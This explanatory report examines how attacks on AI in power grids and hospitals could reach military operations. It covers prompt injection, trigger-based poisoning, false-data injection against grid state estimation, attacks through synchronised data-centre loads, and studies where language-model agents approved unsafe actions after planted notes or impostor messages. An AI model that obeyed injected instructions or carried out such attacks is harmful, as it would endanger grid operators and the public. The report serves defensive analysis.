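# Attacks on AI systems in electricity and health care, and their consequences for military operations

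## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and how could it reach an army?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, or public health and safety, such as the power grid, hospitals, water supply and telephone networks. Their operators use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, including forecasting demand, spotting equipment faults and sorting office mail. Armed forces use AI too, and they also rely on civilian power, transport and medical care. An attack on an AI system in a power company or a hospital could therefore, in principle, delay a military task, but only if several steps all went the attacker's way.

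In 2001, Congress adopted a legal definition of critical infrastructure. It covers physical and virtual systems that the country needs so badly that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on the economy, public health, safety or security. The definition, in the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section, is based on consequences and lists no industries, so its scope is open to dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists defining and identifying such systems among four areas of enduring concern. AI is one of the disputed cases. *The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), from the US policy group ARI, argues that the president should designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector in its own right, a status it lacked at the time.

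### Office computers and machine controllers

A power company uses two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment, such as breakers, pumps and generators. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described the differences in its 2023 guide to OT security. Staff can usually reboot a faulty office server, but operators often cannot reboot a controller in the middle of a continuous process, and they schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while OT often lasts 10 to 15 and may run operating systems that vendors no longer patch. IT departments prioritize keeping data secret and correct, while OT engineers put human safety first and protection of the process second. A security measure that makes sense in an office, such as automatically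 disconnecting a suspicious machine, can be dangerous in a plant.

Operational technology used to run on specialised hardware with no connection to the outside. Companies have since given up much of that isolation by moving to ordinary networking equipment to get remote access and send data to headquarters. A safety instrumented system often remains as a barrier. It uses sensors, logic and actuators to bring a process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary control system, though some newer products let the two communicate or combine them in one device. Where they are still separate, the safety system can shut down a process that a corrupted AI model has pushed towards danger, because the safety system does not depend on the model.

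### Which AI sits where

A predictive model takes in data and produces a number or a category, such as a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand or a label marking a generator's vibration as abnormal. A language model produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through other programs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as working in a loop. The software prompts the model, turns the answer into a call to a tool such as a web browser, and puts the result into the next prompt.

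Engineers use the Purdue model to describe an industrial network as layers, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, maps AI onto those layers.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical role of AI |
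|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that automatically regulate one process | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and operators' screens for one process | Predictive models that flag early signs of equipment trouble |
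| 3: site-wide supervision | Stored measurements and production management | Predictive models for maintenance, and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents, sometimes working on data exported from the levels below |

The table describes typical use, which is changing. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed government and research reports on finance, energy and water and found no explicit example of generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) in OT. They attributed this partly to fear of causing errors in critical equipment. By December 2025, CISA and its partners were describing OT devices that come with AI built in, some of which may need an internet connection to work. An owner can therefore introduce AI at the bottom of the stack just by replacing a controller.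 Staff can also add AI tools at the top without permission. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported on unauthorised AI agents in health care and the danger that they expose personal information.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI

An attack on AI targets an AI system's data, model, inputs, software or computing facilities. In an attack with AI, the attacker uses AI as a tool, and the target can be anything. News reports often confuse the two. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, and ARI's analysts fear that attackers with such a model could exploit flaws at hospitals and utilities faster than those organisations can patch them. That would be an attack with AI even if the hospital owned no AI. A missile strike on a data centre full of AI chips is an attack on AI, and the attacker needs no AI to launch it.

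One operation can attack an AI system, use AI as a tool, and also be an ordinary attack. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to fool both the human recipient and, through hidden instructions, the recipient's AI assistant. The distinction between attacks on AI and attacks that use it still matters because the defences differ. Removing AI from a control room prevents attacks on that AI but does not stop an attacker who uses AI to break in by an older route.

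Security engineers sort the harm into three kinds. An attack harms confidentiality if secrets get out, integrity if data or outputs become wrong, and availability if the system is missing or too slow when someone needs it. (Researchers on attacks against AI tend to write "privacy" for the first of these.)

**Adversarial examples** harm integrity. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misjudges them. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a vision model misread signs that any driver would have recognised. The attacker does not alter the model. Full knowledge of the model makes an effective change to the input easier to find, but querying it repeatedly can be enough. Most demonstrations come from laboratories, and real cases tend to be cruder. Analysts who examined 4,600 web pages that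 a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain identified 100 adversarial examples, and the attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Images are also easier to alter than network traffic, which must remain valid after the change. Researchers who applied image methods to traffic produced examples that could not exist in practice.

In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, corrupting the data used to train a model so that it later behaves wrongly. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), gives an example in which the attacker adds wrongly labelled pictures to the training set, each with a small white square in the corner. The trained model handles normal pictures correctly but gets pictures with the square wrong. Ordinary testing will probably miss this, since the testers'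 pictures have no square. This kind of poisoning harms the model's integrity. Other poisoning makes the model bad at everything, which Kiribuchi and colleagues classify as a harm to integrity and Vassilev and colleagues as a harm to availability. Both classifications are defensible, because a model that is always wrong is effectively unavailable to its users.

Prompt injection applies to language models and the agents that run on them. The attacker places instructions in text or images that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox for a summary, and an incoming message contains an instruction to forward certain emails to an outside address. The assistant forwards them. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and content through the same channel, with no firm boundary between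 them. Forwarding the emails breaches confidentiality, but an injected instruction can also falsify a summary (integrity) or set off a long, pointless task before every answer (availability). Developers have added filters and special training, which help but do not give full protection. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

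In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker reaches a target through a product, model, data source or service that the target gets from someone else. In July 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that helps programmers write code, and inserted malicious instructions into the official version. ARI puts the number of installations at 964,000. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The case is good evidence that an attacker can get into a trusted AI product, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the instructions had run. The damage from a supply-chain compromise depends on what the attacker sends to customers. Integrity is lost first, because customers receive something other than what the supplier meant to send, and confidentiality and availability may then be lost too.

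The remaining type of attack makes the AI unavailable. An attacker can do this by sending the model inputs that demand an unusual amount of computation, which Kiribuchi and colleagues call sponge examples, or by attacking the data centre that runs it. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Iranian state media spoke of strikes on "the enemy's technological infrastructure". This shows, as ARI's analysts argue, that states already choose such targets, but the analysts do not identify a hospital or power company that lost an AI service as a result.

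Stealing a model does not disrupt a system by itself, but an attacker who copies a model by querying it many times can test altered inputs on the copy, then use the successful ones against the original.

### Three links

An attack on an AI system can affect an army through a civilian service only if it compromises the system, the compromise then makes an essential service fail or become unsafe, and this in turn delays or prevents a military task.

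The first link requires that the attacker can gain access to the model's inputs, training data, software, supplier or computers, and that the attack works outside the laboratory. The fault must also last long enough to matter before someone notices it and switches the model off.

The second link is harder to achieve, because the AI's output, or its absence, has to change something the service needs. If a model forecasts demand and the control room has a second forecast from another source, a false number may lead to little more than a phone call to check it. Independent safety systems, manual operation and spare capacity all have to fail or fall short. This link covers unsafe service as well as lost service, because a hospital can stay open and treat people wrongly.

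The third link holds only if a particular military task needs that service at that place and time, and the unit's generators, alternative routes or own medical staff cannot cover the gap. Congress found in 2001 that the "national security apparatus" increasingly depends on a web of infrastructures that includes telecommunications, energy, finance, water and transport. That finding is too general to show that a six-hour blackout in a given town would hold up a given brigade. ARI's analysts expect that an adversary in a maritime conflict would target the AI that supports logistics, ports and troop movement, which is a plausible guess about intentions. Some of that AI belongs to the armed forces, who already use it for logistics and maintenance, and an attack on it could disrupt a military task without first disrupting a civilian service.

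The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the first link, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both. If each were one in ten, to take an invented figure, the chance of the whole chain would be one in a thousand. That is reassuring about accidents and random criminal attacks, but less so about a hostile state, which can pick the one substation or port where the later links are already close to certain. A state can also attack the grid without touching any AI, and presumably will unless the AI offers an easier, quieter or wider way in.

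### AI that advises and AI that acts

How far an attack travels along the chain depends heavily on what the AI can do without a person. CISA and its partners distinguish more passive systems, whose recommendations go through people and existing procedures, from active systems that directly influence control. They caution that problems with active systems can escalate before operators notice them.

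In an example from the same guidance, a fictional company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If an attacker corrupts the model, it may recommend replacing a healthy part, which wastes money, or give no warning about a failing one, which is worse. But the model doesn't control the generator, and technicians have weeks to catch the mistake with their own instruments. They would not have that time if the model were inside a local controller that balances loads, because its output would change the equipment immediately.

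Agents create the same problem at the office levels. Prompt injection can make an assistant that only summarises documents produce a false summary, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that it can make an agent with tools run the attacker's code or send out data. The agent's reach depends on the accounts and permissions its owner has given it, and an owner in a hurry may have given it broad access.

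AI systems that only give advice can also cause harm, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). An operator who approves every recommendation unread will not stop a bad one. A system's Purdue level alone doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A model in a Level 1 controller that can move one setting between fixed limits may be less dangerous than an office agent with an administrator's password.

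## How could an attack on AI disturb the electricity supply?

Generators have to feed power into the grid at almost the same moment that customers use it, so a power company spends much of its time predicting how much electricity people will want tomorrow and what will happen to the network if someone opens a switch. AI now helps with both kinds of prediction. If an attacker corrupts a prediction, whether the supply is disrupted depends on who or what acts on it and whether anything checks it against the real network.

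### What AI does in a power company

A demand forecasting model predicts electricity demand for the coming hours or days from past consumption, often with weather and calendar data. Companies use the forecasts to plan maintenance and storage. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) compares eight models on day-ahead forecasts. Four are foundation models, already trained on large amounts of other data, so a utility does not have to train one from scratch. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) covers solar and wind output as well as demand.

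A forecast can affect the electricity supply without anyone acting on it if another program uses it. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which household meters feed a forecasting model at a local control centre, and the forecast then informs market bids and battery charging. False meter readings can lead to wrong market orders or unnecessary load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off customers to keep the rest of the network in balance.

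Apart from the small models inside local controllers, most models for fault detection and maintenance only alert a technician. Control-room assistants are newer. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical transmission company whose assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network's layout. An attacker corrupts one of these document sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The scenario relies only on two known problems, prompt injection and automation bias.

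Some AI agents can operate a grid themselves. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) lists five language-model systems for grid work and classes four as able to execute actions. GAIA, for example, sets the output of generators, and Grid-Agent tries to clear overloads. The fifth, ChatGrid, only draws pictures of the grid and answers questions. All five come from research publications, and Rafy names no power company that has put one in charge of live equipment. The industry seems to be at the testing stage. Xia (2026) notes in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that the US Department of Energy released a testbed for evaluating agents in operational technology in July 2026.

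### How false readings pass the checks

No power company can afford an accurate meter at every point of its network, so software calculates the network's condition from incomplete and noisy measurements, using the equations that relate voltages to power flows. This is called state estimation. The same equations help to find bad readings. The software finds the condition that best fits all the measurements, calculates what each meter should have shown, and subtracts this from the actual reading to get the residual. A broken meter usually produces a large residual, which sets off an alarm.

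Suppose two meters measure the voltage at the same point, and the true value is 1.040 on a scale where 1 is the nominal voltage. If an attacker changes one reading to 1.020, the best estimate becomes 1.030. Each reading then differs from the estimate by 0.010, and these differences, called residuals, reveal that the meters disagree. If the attacker changes both readings to 1.030, the estimate is still 1.030, but both residuals are zero.

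In a real network, the meters measure different quantities in different places, so the attacker has to keep all the false values consistent with the physics. In simplified form, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the true condition of the network, H is a matrix that expresses the network equations, and e is noise. The software computes an estimate x̂ and examines the residual z − Hx̂. If the attacker adds false values of the form Hc, where c is the error they want to create, the estimate moves to x̂ + c. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c), which equals the original, z − Hx̂. Xia traces this result, the basis of much later work on false data injection, to a 2009 paper by Liu, Ning and Reiter.

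The attacker has to know the network model and control enough of the readings. This is easier in a local distribution network, where the operator has few good meters. In Xia's simulated network, the operator measures directly only at the substation, the voltage regulators and four switches. For the rest, it relies on forecasts of each customer's load, which are typically 30% off, and on readings that solar systems send through their manufacturers' cloud services. The estimator has very little to compare the solar readings with, so when a solar system's reported power changes, typically only about 1% of the change shows up in that reading's residual and the rest goes into the estimate.

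This becomes dangerous when someone uses the estimate to decide whether an action is safe. Here is an invented case with a voltage limit of 1.050:

| | True value | Calculated from false readings |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage before the action | 1.040 | 1.030 |
| Rise that the action causes | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Voltage after the action | 1.055 | 1.045 |
| Result | Over the limit | Approved |

If an AI agent proposed the action, it probably used the same estimate as the safety check, so the two will agree. Their agreement does not independently confirm that the action is safe, because both depend on the same readings. This is a common-cause failure, in which safeguards that are supposed to be separate fail for the same reason.

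### Testing the safety check with false data

Xia measured how often this happens on a standard simulated feeder, the local network that carries power from a substation to customers. The feeder has 123 connection points and 26 solar systems with a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. The operator has told some solar systems to limit their output, and a request arrives to lift the limit. More solar output raises the voltage, which must stay below 1.050.

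Xia deliberately made the 1,654 requests difficult. About half would push the highest true voltage to between 1.0505 and 1.065, and the others would leave it between 1.040 and 1.0495. Some cases had correct data, and others had false readings or mistakes in the company's records. The main attack results come from 147 unsafe requests in which the attacker controlled the readings from every solar power system.

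The ordinary check simulates each requested action on a model of the network, starting from the estimated state, and runs two statistical tests on the residuals. With correct data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Under attack, it approved 95% of unsafe requests. In a typical case where the attacker aimed just below the limit, the false data raised the main test statistic by 0.9, but a rise of about 30 was needed to trigger the alarm.

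Xia then tried several remedies.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary check with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary check with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the solar systems for their voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Comparing independent meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
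| Using independent meters in place of the estimate, plus a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A safety margin gives little protection against an attacker who knows its size and aims just inside it. Querying the solar systems again is nearly useless because the attacker can answer that query too. Customers' smart meters report through a separate channel, but they help only if the check uses them correctly. When Xia only compared their readings with the estimate, the attacker could hide the error at a few points by keeping it within the meters' own inaccuracy.

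The successful check uses metered voltages instead of the estimated voltage. It takes readings from the four metered points where the action should raise the voltage most, adds the predicted rise to each, and compares the totals with the limit. In the invented case above, it would add 0.015 to the true reading of 1.040 and reject the action because the total, 1.055, is over the limit. It can also make a quarter or half of the change first and test whether the voltage responds as predicted. None of the requests it wrongly allowed exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

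However, this check rejects 22% of safe requests, against 3% for the ordinary one. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because every safe request in the study lay within 1% of the limit, and most of those rejected were the closest to it. Without the trial step, the check rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit and only 1% of those furthest from it. A wrongly rejected request wastes some solar power until an operator looks at it.

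Feeding the extra readings into the state estimator and keeping the ordinary check let through 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct comparison, when both methods were tuned to reject safe requests equally often. The four good readings typically pulled the estimate only about a sixth of the way back to the truth, because the false solar readings outweighed them.

The 3.1% figure assumes an attacker who designed the false data to beat the ordinary check. Xia also let the attacker study the new check, and tested the resulting attacks on 300 fresh cases, of which 143 were unsafe. These attacks targeted the other number in the sum, the predicted rise. The network model used the solar systems' own reports to infer how much more they could produce, so false reports made the rise look small, and the check approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia closed this route by calculating the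 rise from limits the operator had set, but adapted attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests approved. The 20% figure is more relevant for a determined state attacker, and it may be too low, because Xia's attacker chose from a fixed pool of 18 candidate attacks per case.

Mistakes in the company's records can have similar effects, even without an attacker. When the records put a solar system on the wrong phase (one of the three circuits in an ordinary power line), the ordinary check approved 42% of unsafe requests. The new check reduced this to 12%. It did less well here because the same records also list the phase of each smart meter.

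Xia also gave the decision to Anthropic's language models Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, with tools for reading the estimate, simulating the action and querying the independent meters. Across 174 unsafe requests under attack, none of the models' decisions broke the voltage limit, because they usually read the independent meters without being told to. Xia had expected them to fail as the ordinary check had. The models were also cautious in safe cases, where they carried out only 68–76% of the extra output requested.

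When a planted note claimed that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. The new check, which runs outside the agents, would have blocked all three. The result of zero in 174 is encouraging, but it has not been tested against attackers who adapt to the agents' habits.

### Why other tests gave different results

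Rafy's TwinGridShield also simulates each proposed action on a small standard network with 14 connection points before releasing it. In 500 trials under attack, it released no unsafe actions, while a filter that looked for suspicious text let 210 through. However, the proposals came from a random generator with an 84% chance of choosing an unsafe action, not from a language model. More importantly, Rafy used the same network model and data to determine both which actions were unsafe and which to release, so the result confirms only that the software follows its own rule, as Rafy acknowledges.

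Rafy's more informative test introduced errors into the check's model that were not designed to deceive it. With errors of up to 20% in the measured loads, the check accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions. When the power lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09%. Xia built a version of the check that also calculates voltages, and this version approved every unsafe request under the false-data attack.

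*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with overloaded lines that a language model has to repair in several steps. A check that requires a fully repaired network after every action blocks all the intermediate steps, and under it the network never recovered in 21 test episodes. A check that measures only the total overload can allow harmful actions. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 although one line's overload nearly doubles. SiLR therefore checks each line separately and blocks any action that overloads a new line or makes an existing overload noticeably worse. With this rule, the model repaired the network in all 21 episodes.

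In 60 further episodes the attackers could rewrite the model's instructions and everything it observed, and no attack succeeded. With so few episodes, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network ended up worse than with no intervention, or if the system reported a recovery that had not happened. One of their attacks told the model to make tiny, useless adjustments. If that leaves the lines overloaded, the recovery has failed and customers are still waiting for the network to be fixed, but the attack does not count as successful.

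Both figures are zero because the attacker can corrupt the language model but not the simulator that checks it, and the simulator starts from the true state of the network. In Xia's attack, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the readings that the checker uses to work out that state.

In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), language models also do much of the checking. Five copies of a model play the staff of a simulated nuclear control room, including a safety adviser, and attackers send them messages while posing as managers, regulators or suppliers. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions. When Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded. New attacks, generated separately against two of the models, succeeded more often, at 23.7% against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5.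 Both are small models, and at least Claude Haiku 4.5 has a newer version, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

The same defence can protect one model and make another more vulnerable, which is probably the more lasting finding. With ten extra safety rules in force, adding the safety adviser cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4%, but raised them on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. The adviser ran on the same model as the other agents, and the Claude version approved many requests from impostors that the GPT version vetoed. Lee and colleagues ran each setting with only one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. No recorded attack succeeded against all four models, which suggests that a team that mixes models would be harder to fool.

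| Study | What the attacker controls | What checks the action | Unsafe outcomes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia | Readings from solar systems | Network model that uses those readings | 95% |
| Xia, new check | The same | Network model plus independent meters | 3.1%, or 20% with adapted attacks |
| Rafy | Text that an agent would read | Network model with true data | 0 of 500 |
| Zhou and colleagues | The model's instructions and observations | Simulator with true data | 0 of 60 |
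| Lee and colleagues | Messages to the control room | Language models, fixed rules and a simulated approver | 8.7–37.5% |

The percentages suggest putting effort into physical checks, which stop a misled language model quite reliably as long as the attacker cannot also choose the data the check uses. They cannot be used to rank the systems, because the studies used different cases and definitions of harm.

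### Attacks on demand forecasts

The strongest recent result on forecasting concerns the hours after a blackout, when engineers restore power in stages. They sometimes start by running parts of the network as separate microgrids with their own generation. Each stage must add no more load than the local sources can carry. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) altered a few of the weather values in a forecasting model's input, planned the restoration from the false forecast, and tested the plan against the true loads. Weather data are a natural target because they often come from outside services.

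In the worst-hit of four simulated microgrids, altering four values left 81% of the load without power. Altering six values in a second microgrid left 22% without power, and altering eight in a third left 1%. The fourth microgrid recovered completely.

Spare balancing capacity seems to explain much of the difference. When the worst-hit microgrid failed in the second stage, the two load figures, 2,822 and 2,844 kilowatts, were only 22 kilowatts apart, a difference of less than 1%. The same microgrid had coped with a gap of 21 kilowatts in the first stage, when its sources still had room to adjust. In the second stage, its sources could not raise their output fast enough to cover the gap.

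A plan that fails over a difference of less than 1% would often fail without an attacker. Chao and colleagues assume that the forecast is accurate apart from the attack, whereas Xia, using a version of the same feeder, assumes that individual loads typically differ from their forecasts by 30%. Such errors partly cancel when many loads are added together, but hardly enough for 22 kilowatts to stand out. The result is therefore better evidence that margins are thin after a blackout than that the attack is powerful. The attack also works only after a blackout, so it would prolong an outage that something else had caused.

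The size of a forecasting error is a poor guide to the damage it causes. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) poisoned models that forecast the output of small local generators, so that a hidden trigger in the input produced a false forecast. The attack worked better when they chose the timing and shape of the error according to what the network was doing. Pushing the forecast as close as possible to a simple false pattern did not necessarily cause the greatest losses. A utility that tests its forecasting model only for average accuracy under attack could therefore miss the most damaging attacks.

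Defences for forecasts are improving. Shi and colleagues put a detector in front of the forecasting model and repair any input the detector rejects, using data from a similar earlier period for the same customer. The best version scored above 0.91 in every test on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Repair removed up to 83% of the error in the inputs. Detection and repair took 8 milliseconds in total on average, fast enough for a local control centre. But the tests used two existing attack methods and assumed that the attacker did not know the detector's exact settings. Results were much worse in Xia's tests, where the attacker knew the settings.

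### What stands between a wrong decision and a blackout

Most of these experiments end with a simulated value exceeding a limit. In Xia's study, the worst unsafe request would bring the voltage to 1.065, which breaches a service standard and may strain equipment. That would not normally cause a power cut, because several other things would have to fail first.

**Protective relays** measure current or voltage at one place and open a circuit breaker when the value crosses a threshold, often within a fraction of a second. False data in the forecast or the control room's state estimate does not affect a conventional relay, which uses neither. However, relays protect equipment by disconnecting it. When one line goes out of service, its power flows through others, and if they overload, their relays may disconnect them too. A local fault can grow into a large blackout this way. The grid studies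 by Xia, Rafy, and Zhou and colleagues calculate steady conditions and leave out the seconds in which relays act, and Rafy's study explicitly excludes cascades. This omission could make the simulated harm too large or too small. Relays also depend on correct settings, which a misled operator may change in Thapa and colleagues' scenario.

**Reserves** are generators and batteries that can quickly supply more or less power than planned. They cover ordinary forecasting errors and will usually cover a false forecast of the same size. Chao and colleagues include a limited form of reserve in their model, and the outcome depends on it. Rafy's model assigns any imbalance to a single generator within its limits, so it cannot show how a shortage would develop over time. Spare generation in the next county will not fix a local problem such as too high a voltage on one feeder. *Technical Report on Resilient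 and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) lists large, fast-changing AI data-centre loads as a separate emerging challenge.

Operators can telephone a substation, refuse a recommendation or switch to manual control, but none of these studies tested those responses. Xia's and Rafy's checks pass rejected actions to a person, but no person took part in the experiments, and Lee and colleagues replaced the human approver with a fixed set of rules. An operator with an independent reading might catch the error at once, but might miss it during a night shift with dozens of alarms on the screen and a reassuring recommendation from the assistant.

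The last barrier is that an attack on one feeder has limited reach. All 26 solar systems in Xia's network together can produce 8.13 megawatts, while a large power station produces around a thousand. Losing the whole feeder would cut off its customers but barely affect the national grid. To cause a wide blackout this way, an attacker would have to mislead many feeders at about the same time, and none of the simulations includes more than one. Shared suppliers make this more plausible. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the solar inverters and cloud platforms of three major manufacturers, which could allow an attacker to take over whole fleets of devices. But such an attacker could also switch the devices off directly, without deceiving any AI, much as the malware behind Ukraine's 2016 blackout worked through the grid's own control protocols.

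## Could AI data centres be used to disturb the grid?

False data injection deceives the people and programs that run the grid, but an attacker could also disturb the grid by changing the demand for electricity. One AI data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, and many sites rent their computers to the public, so an outsider can influence part of that demand. So far, the evidence that a deliberate attack could work comes from simulations and one very small field test, though accidental disturbances have been much larger.

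### Why AI computing is an unusual load

A town's demand is fairly smooth because people don't all switch their kettles on at the same moment. In AI training, many chips work on one model together. They calculate for a fraction of a second, exchange results, then calculate again, and they draw much less power while they wait for data. The demand of the whole job can therefore rise and fall about once a second. *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded this on a single graphics processor. A well-optimised training job drew almost constant power, while a badly optimised one jumped between a high and a low level in nearly identical cycles. Answering users' questions also takes bursts of power, but the questions arrive at unrelated times, so the bursts average out.

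A data centre's power supplies absorb very fast changes in its electricity demand. Slower changes reach the grid and affect its generators, which are heavy rotating machines that tend to oscillate at certain natural frequencies. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that these swings in demand can "cause physical damage" to grid equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

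Data centres can also stop drawing power from the grid in an instant. When the supply is poor, they switch automatically to batteries and generators installed to protect the computers. The computers keep running, but the grid is left with too much electricity.

### How separate jobs add up

A site that rents computers to many customers should have steadier power demand than one that trains a single large model, because the customers' jobs have different rhythms and fall into step only briefly. If 100 jobs each swing by one megawatt, the total swings by 100 megawatts when they are in step, but typically by only about 10 when their timing is random, because the combined swing then grows with the square root of the number of jobs.

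Alexakis and colleagues simulated a site that uses about 60% of its electricity for training and varied only how the jobs share it.

| Training jobs on the site | Peak-to-peak swing, as a share of mean demand |
|---|---|
| One job, or many that an attacker has synchronised | 58% |
| Many jobs with well-spread rhythms | 12% |
| Three large jobs that use 40% of the site's power, and many small ones | 29% |

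The 29% case involves no attacker. The three large jobs have similar rhythms, so they drift back into step every few seconds. Alexakis and colleagues regard this as the most realistic of the three cases, but they provide no records from a real site to support this.

In their attack, someone rents a large share of the computers and runs synchronised training jobs that are deliberately inefficient. Each job looks as if an unskilled customer wrote it. In the terms used earlier, this is an attack with AI, although the attacker cares only about the electricity the AI uses. Older proposals for attacking the grid through demand required control of huge numbers of devices, such as air conditioners, whereas here the attacker can rent the computers. Rental companies limit how much one customer can take, so the attacker would need several false identities. Scale is probably a bigger obstacle. At roughly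 one kilowatt per high-end chip, 100 megawatts means about 100,000 chips, which would be hard to rent without anyone noticing.

### What was measured and what was simulated

Alexakis and colleagues got permission to try the idea on one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers. They had no access to its graphics processors, so they used several nodes with ordinary processors. They raised and lowered the load once a second. In their laboratory about a kilometre away, which shares a substation with the supercomputer, the voltage also began to oscillate once a second, by 0.2 volts from peak to trough.

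The matching rhythm is good evidence that the effect travels beyond the site. But 0.2 volts is less than 0.1% of a 230-volt supply, far too little to make protective equipment disconnect anything. One also cannot simply scale the result up to a large attack. The team used only a small share of the machine, and its batteries and flywheels probably smoothed the load. An effect is also much easier to see in a laboratory on the same substation than at a power station across the country.

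The results for a national grid come from a simulation by Alexakis and colleagues, who used public information to build a model resembling the Saudi transmission network, with 799 connection points and 73 generators. In one trial, 20 real servers together drawing about 9 kilowatts produced the load pattern, and the team scaled up their measured power more than 100,000 times to represent a site averaging 1,000 megawatts. The trial assumed that the attacker controlled all of the site's computing. Demand swung between about 700 and 1,400 megawatts, and the speed of a nearby generator oscillated with it. This is close to a worst case, because 20 servers in one room are easier to synchronise than the tens of thousands in a real site of that size.

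A second simulation used a standard test network with 68 connection points. Generators have controllers that normally damp oscillations, but large swings in demand pushed these controllers to their limits, and the worst-affected generator swung about nine times as much as a simpler calculation had predicted. Alexakis and colleagues had reduced that generator's inertia to bring out the effect. Even then, the oscillation stayed within bounds, and they report no power cut in either network.

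### Finding and rescheduling the jobs

The defence that Alexakis and colleagues propose works inside the data centre. The operator records the power of each job and of the whole site, and subtracts the averages so that only the swings remain. If p is one job's swing and q is the combined swing of all the others, the job's contribution to the oscillation is the sum over time of

(p + q)² − q² = p² + 2pq

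The p² term is the job's own swing. The 2pq term is positive if the job tends to rise when the others rise, and negative if it tends to rise when they fall. The operator flags the jobs with the largest totals. In a simulated site with 5,040 nodes, this method ranked all 3,455 nodes of the three dominant jobs above every other node. The method can't distinguish an attacker from a careless customer, but the operator can treat both the same way.

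The remedy is to lengthen the pauses in the faster jobs until all the jobs have cycles of the same length, then delay each one so that its peaks fall between the others' peaks. In the trial with 20 real servers, this cut the typical (root-mean-square) swing from 199 to 31 megawatts. In a simulation of two large sites in different cities, it reduced voltage oscillations in the region between them by 47–76% and kept 96.8% of the computing throughput.

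That penalty is low because the two sites already had similar rhythms, so the faster one had to slow down by only 6%. The team also applied the method to the three dominant jobs in the 29% case, slowing them all to the pace of the slowest. This implies that the fastest job would complete 36% fewer steps per second, and a customer who pays by the hour would probably object to that. The typical swing fell only from 26.6 to 17.3 megawatts, although it fell by 88% in the frequency range that the team considered most dangerous.

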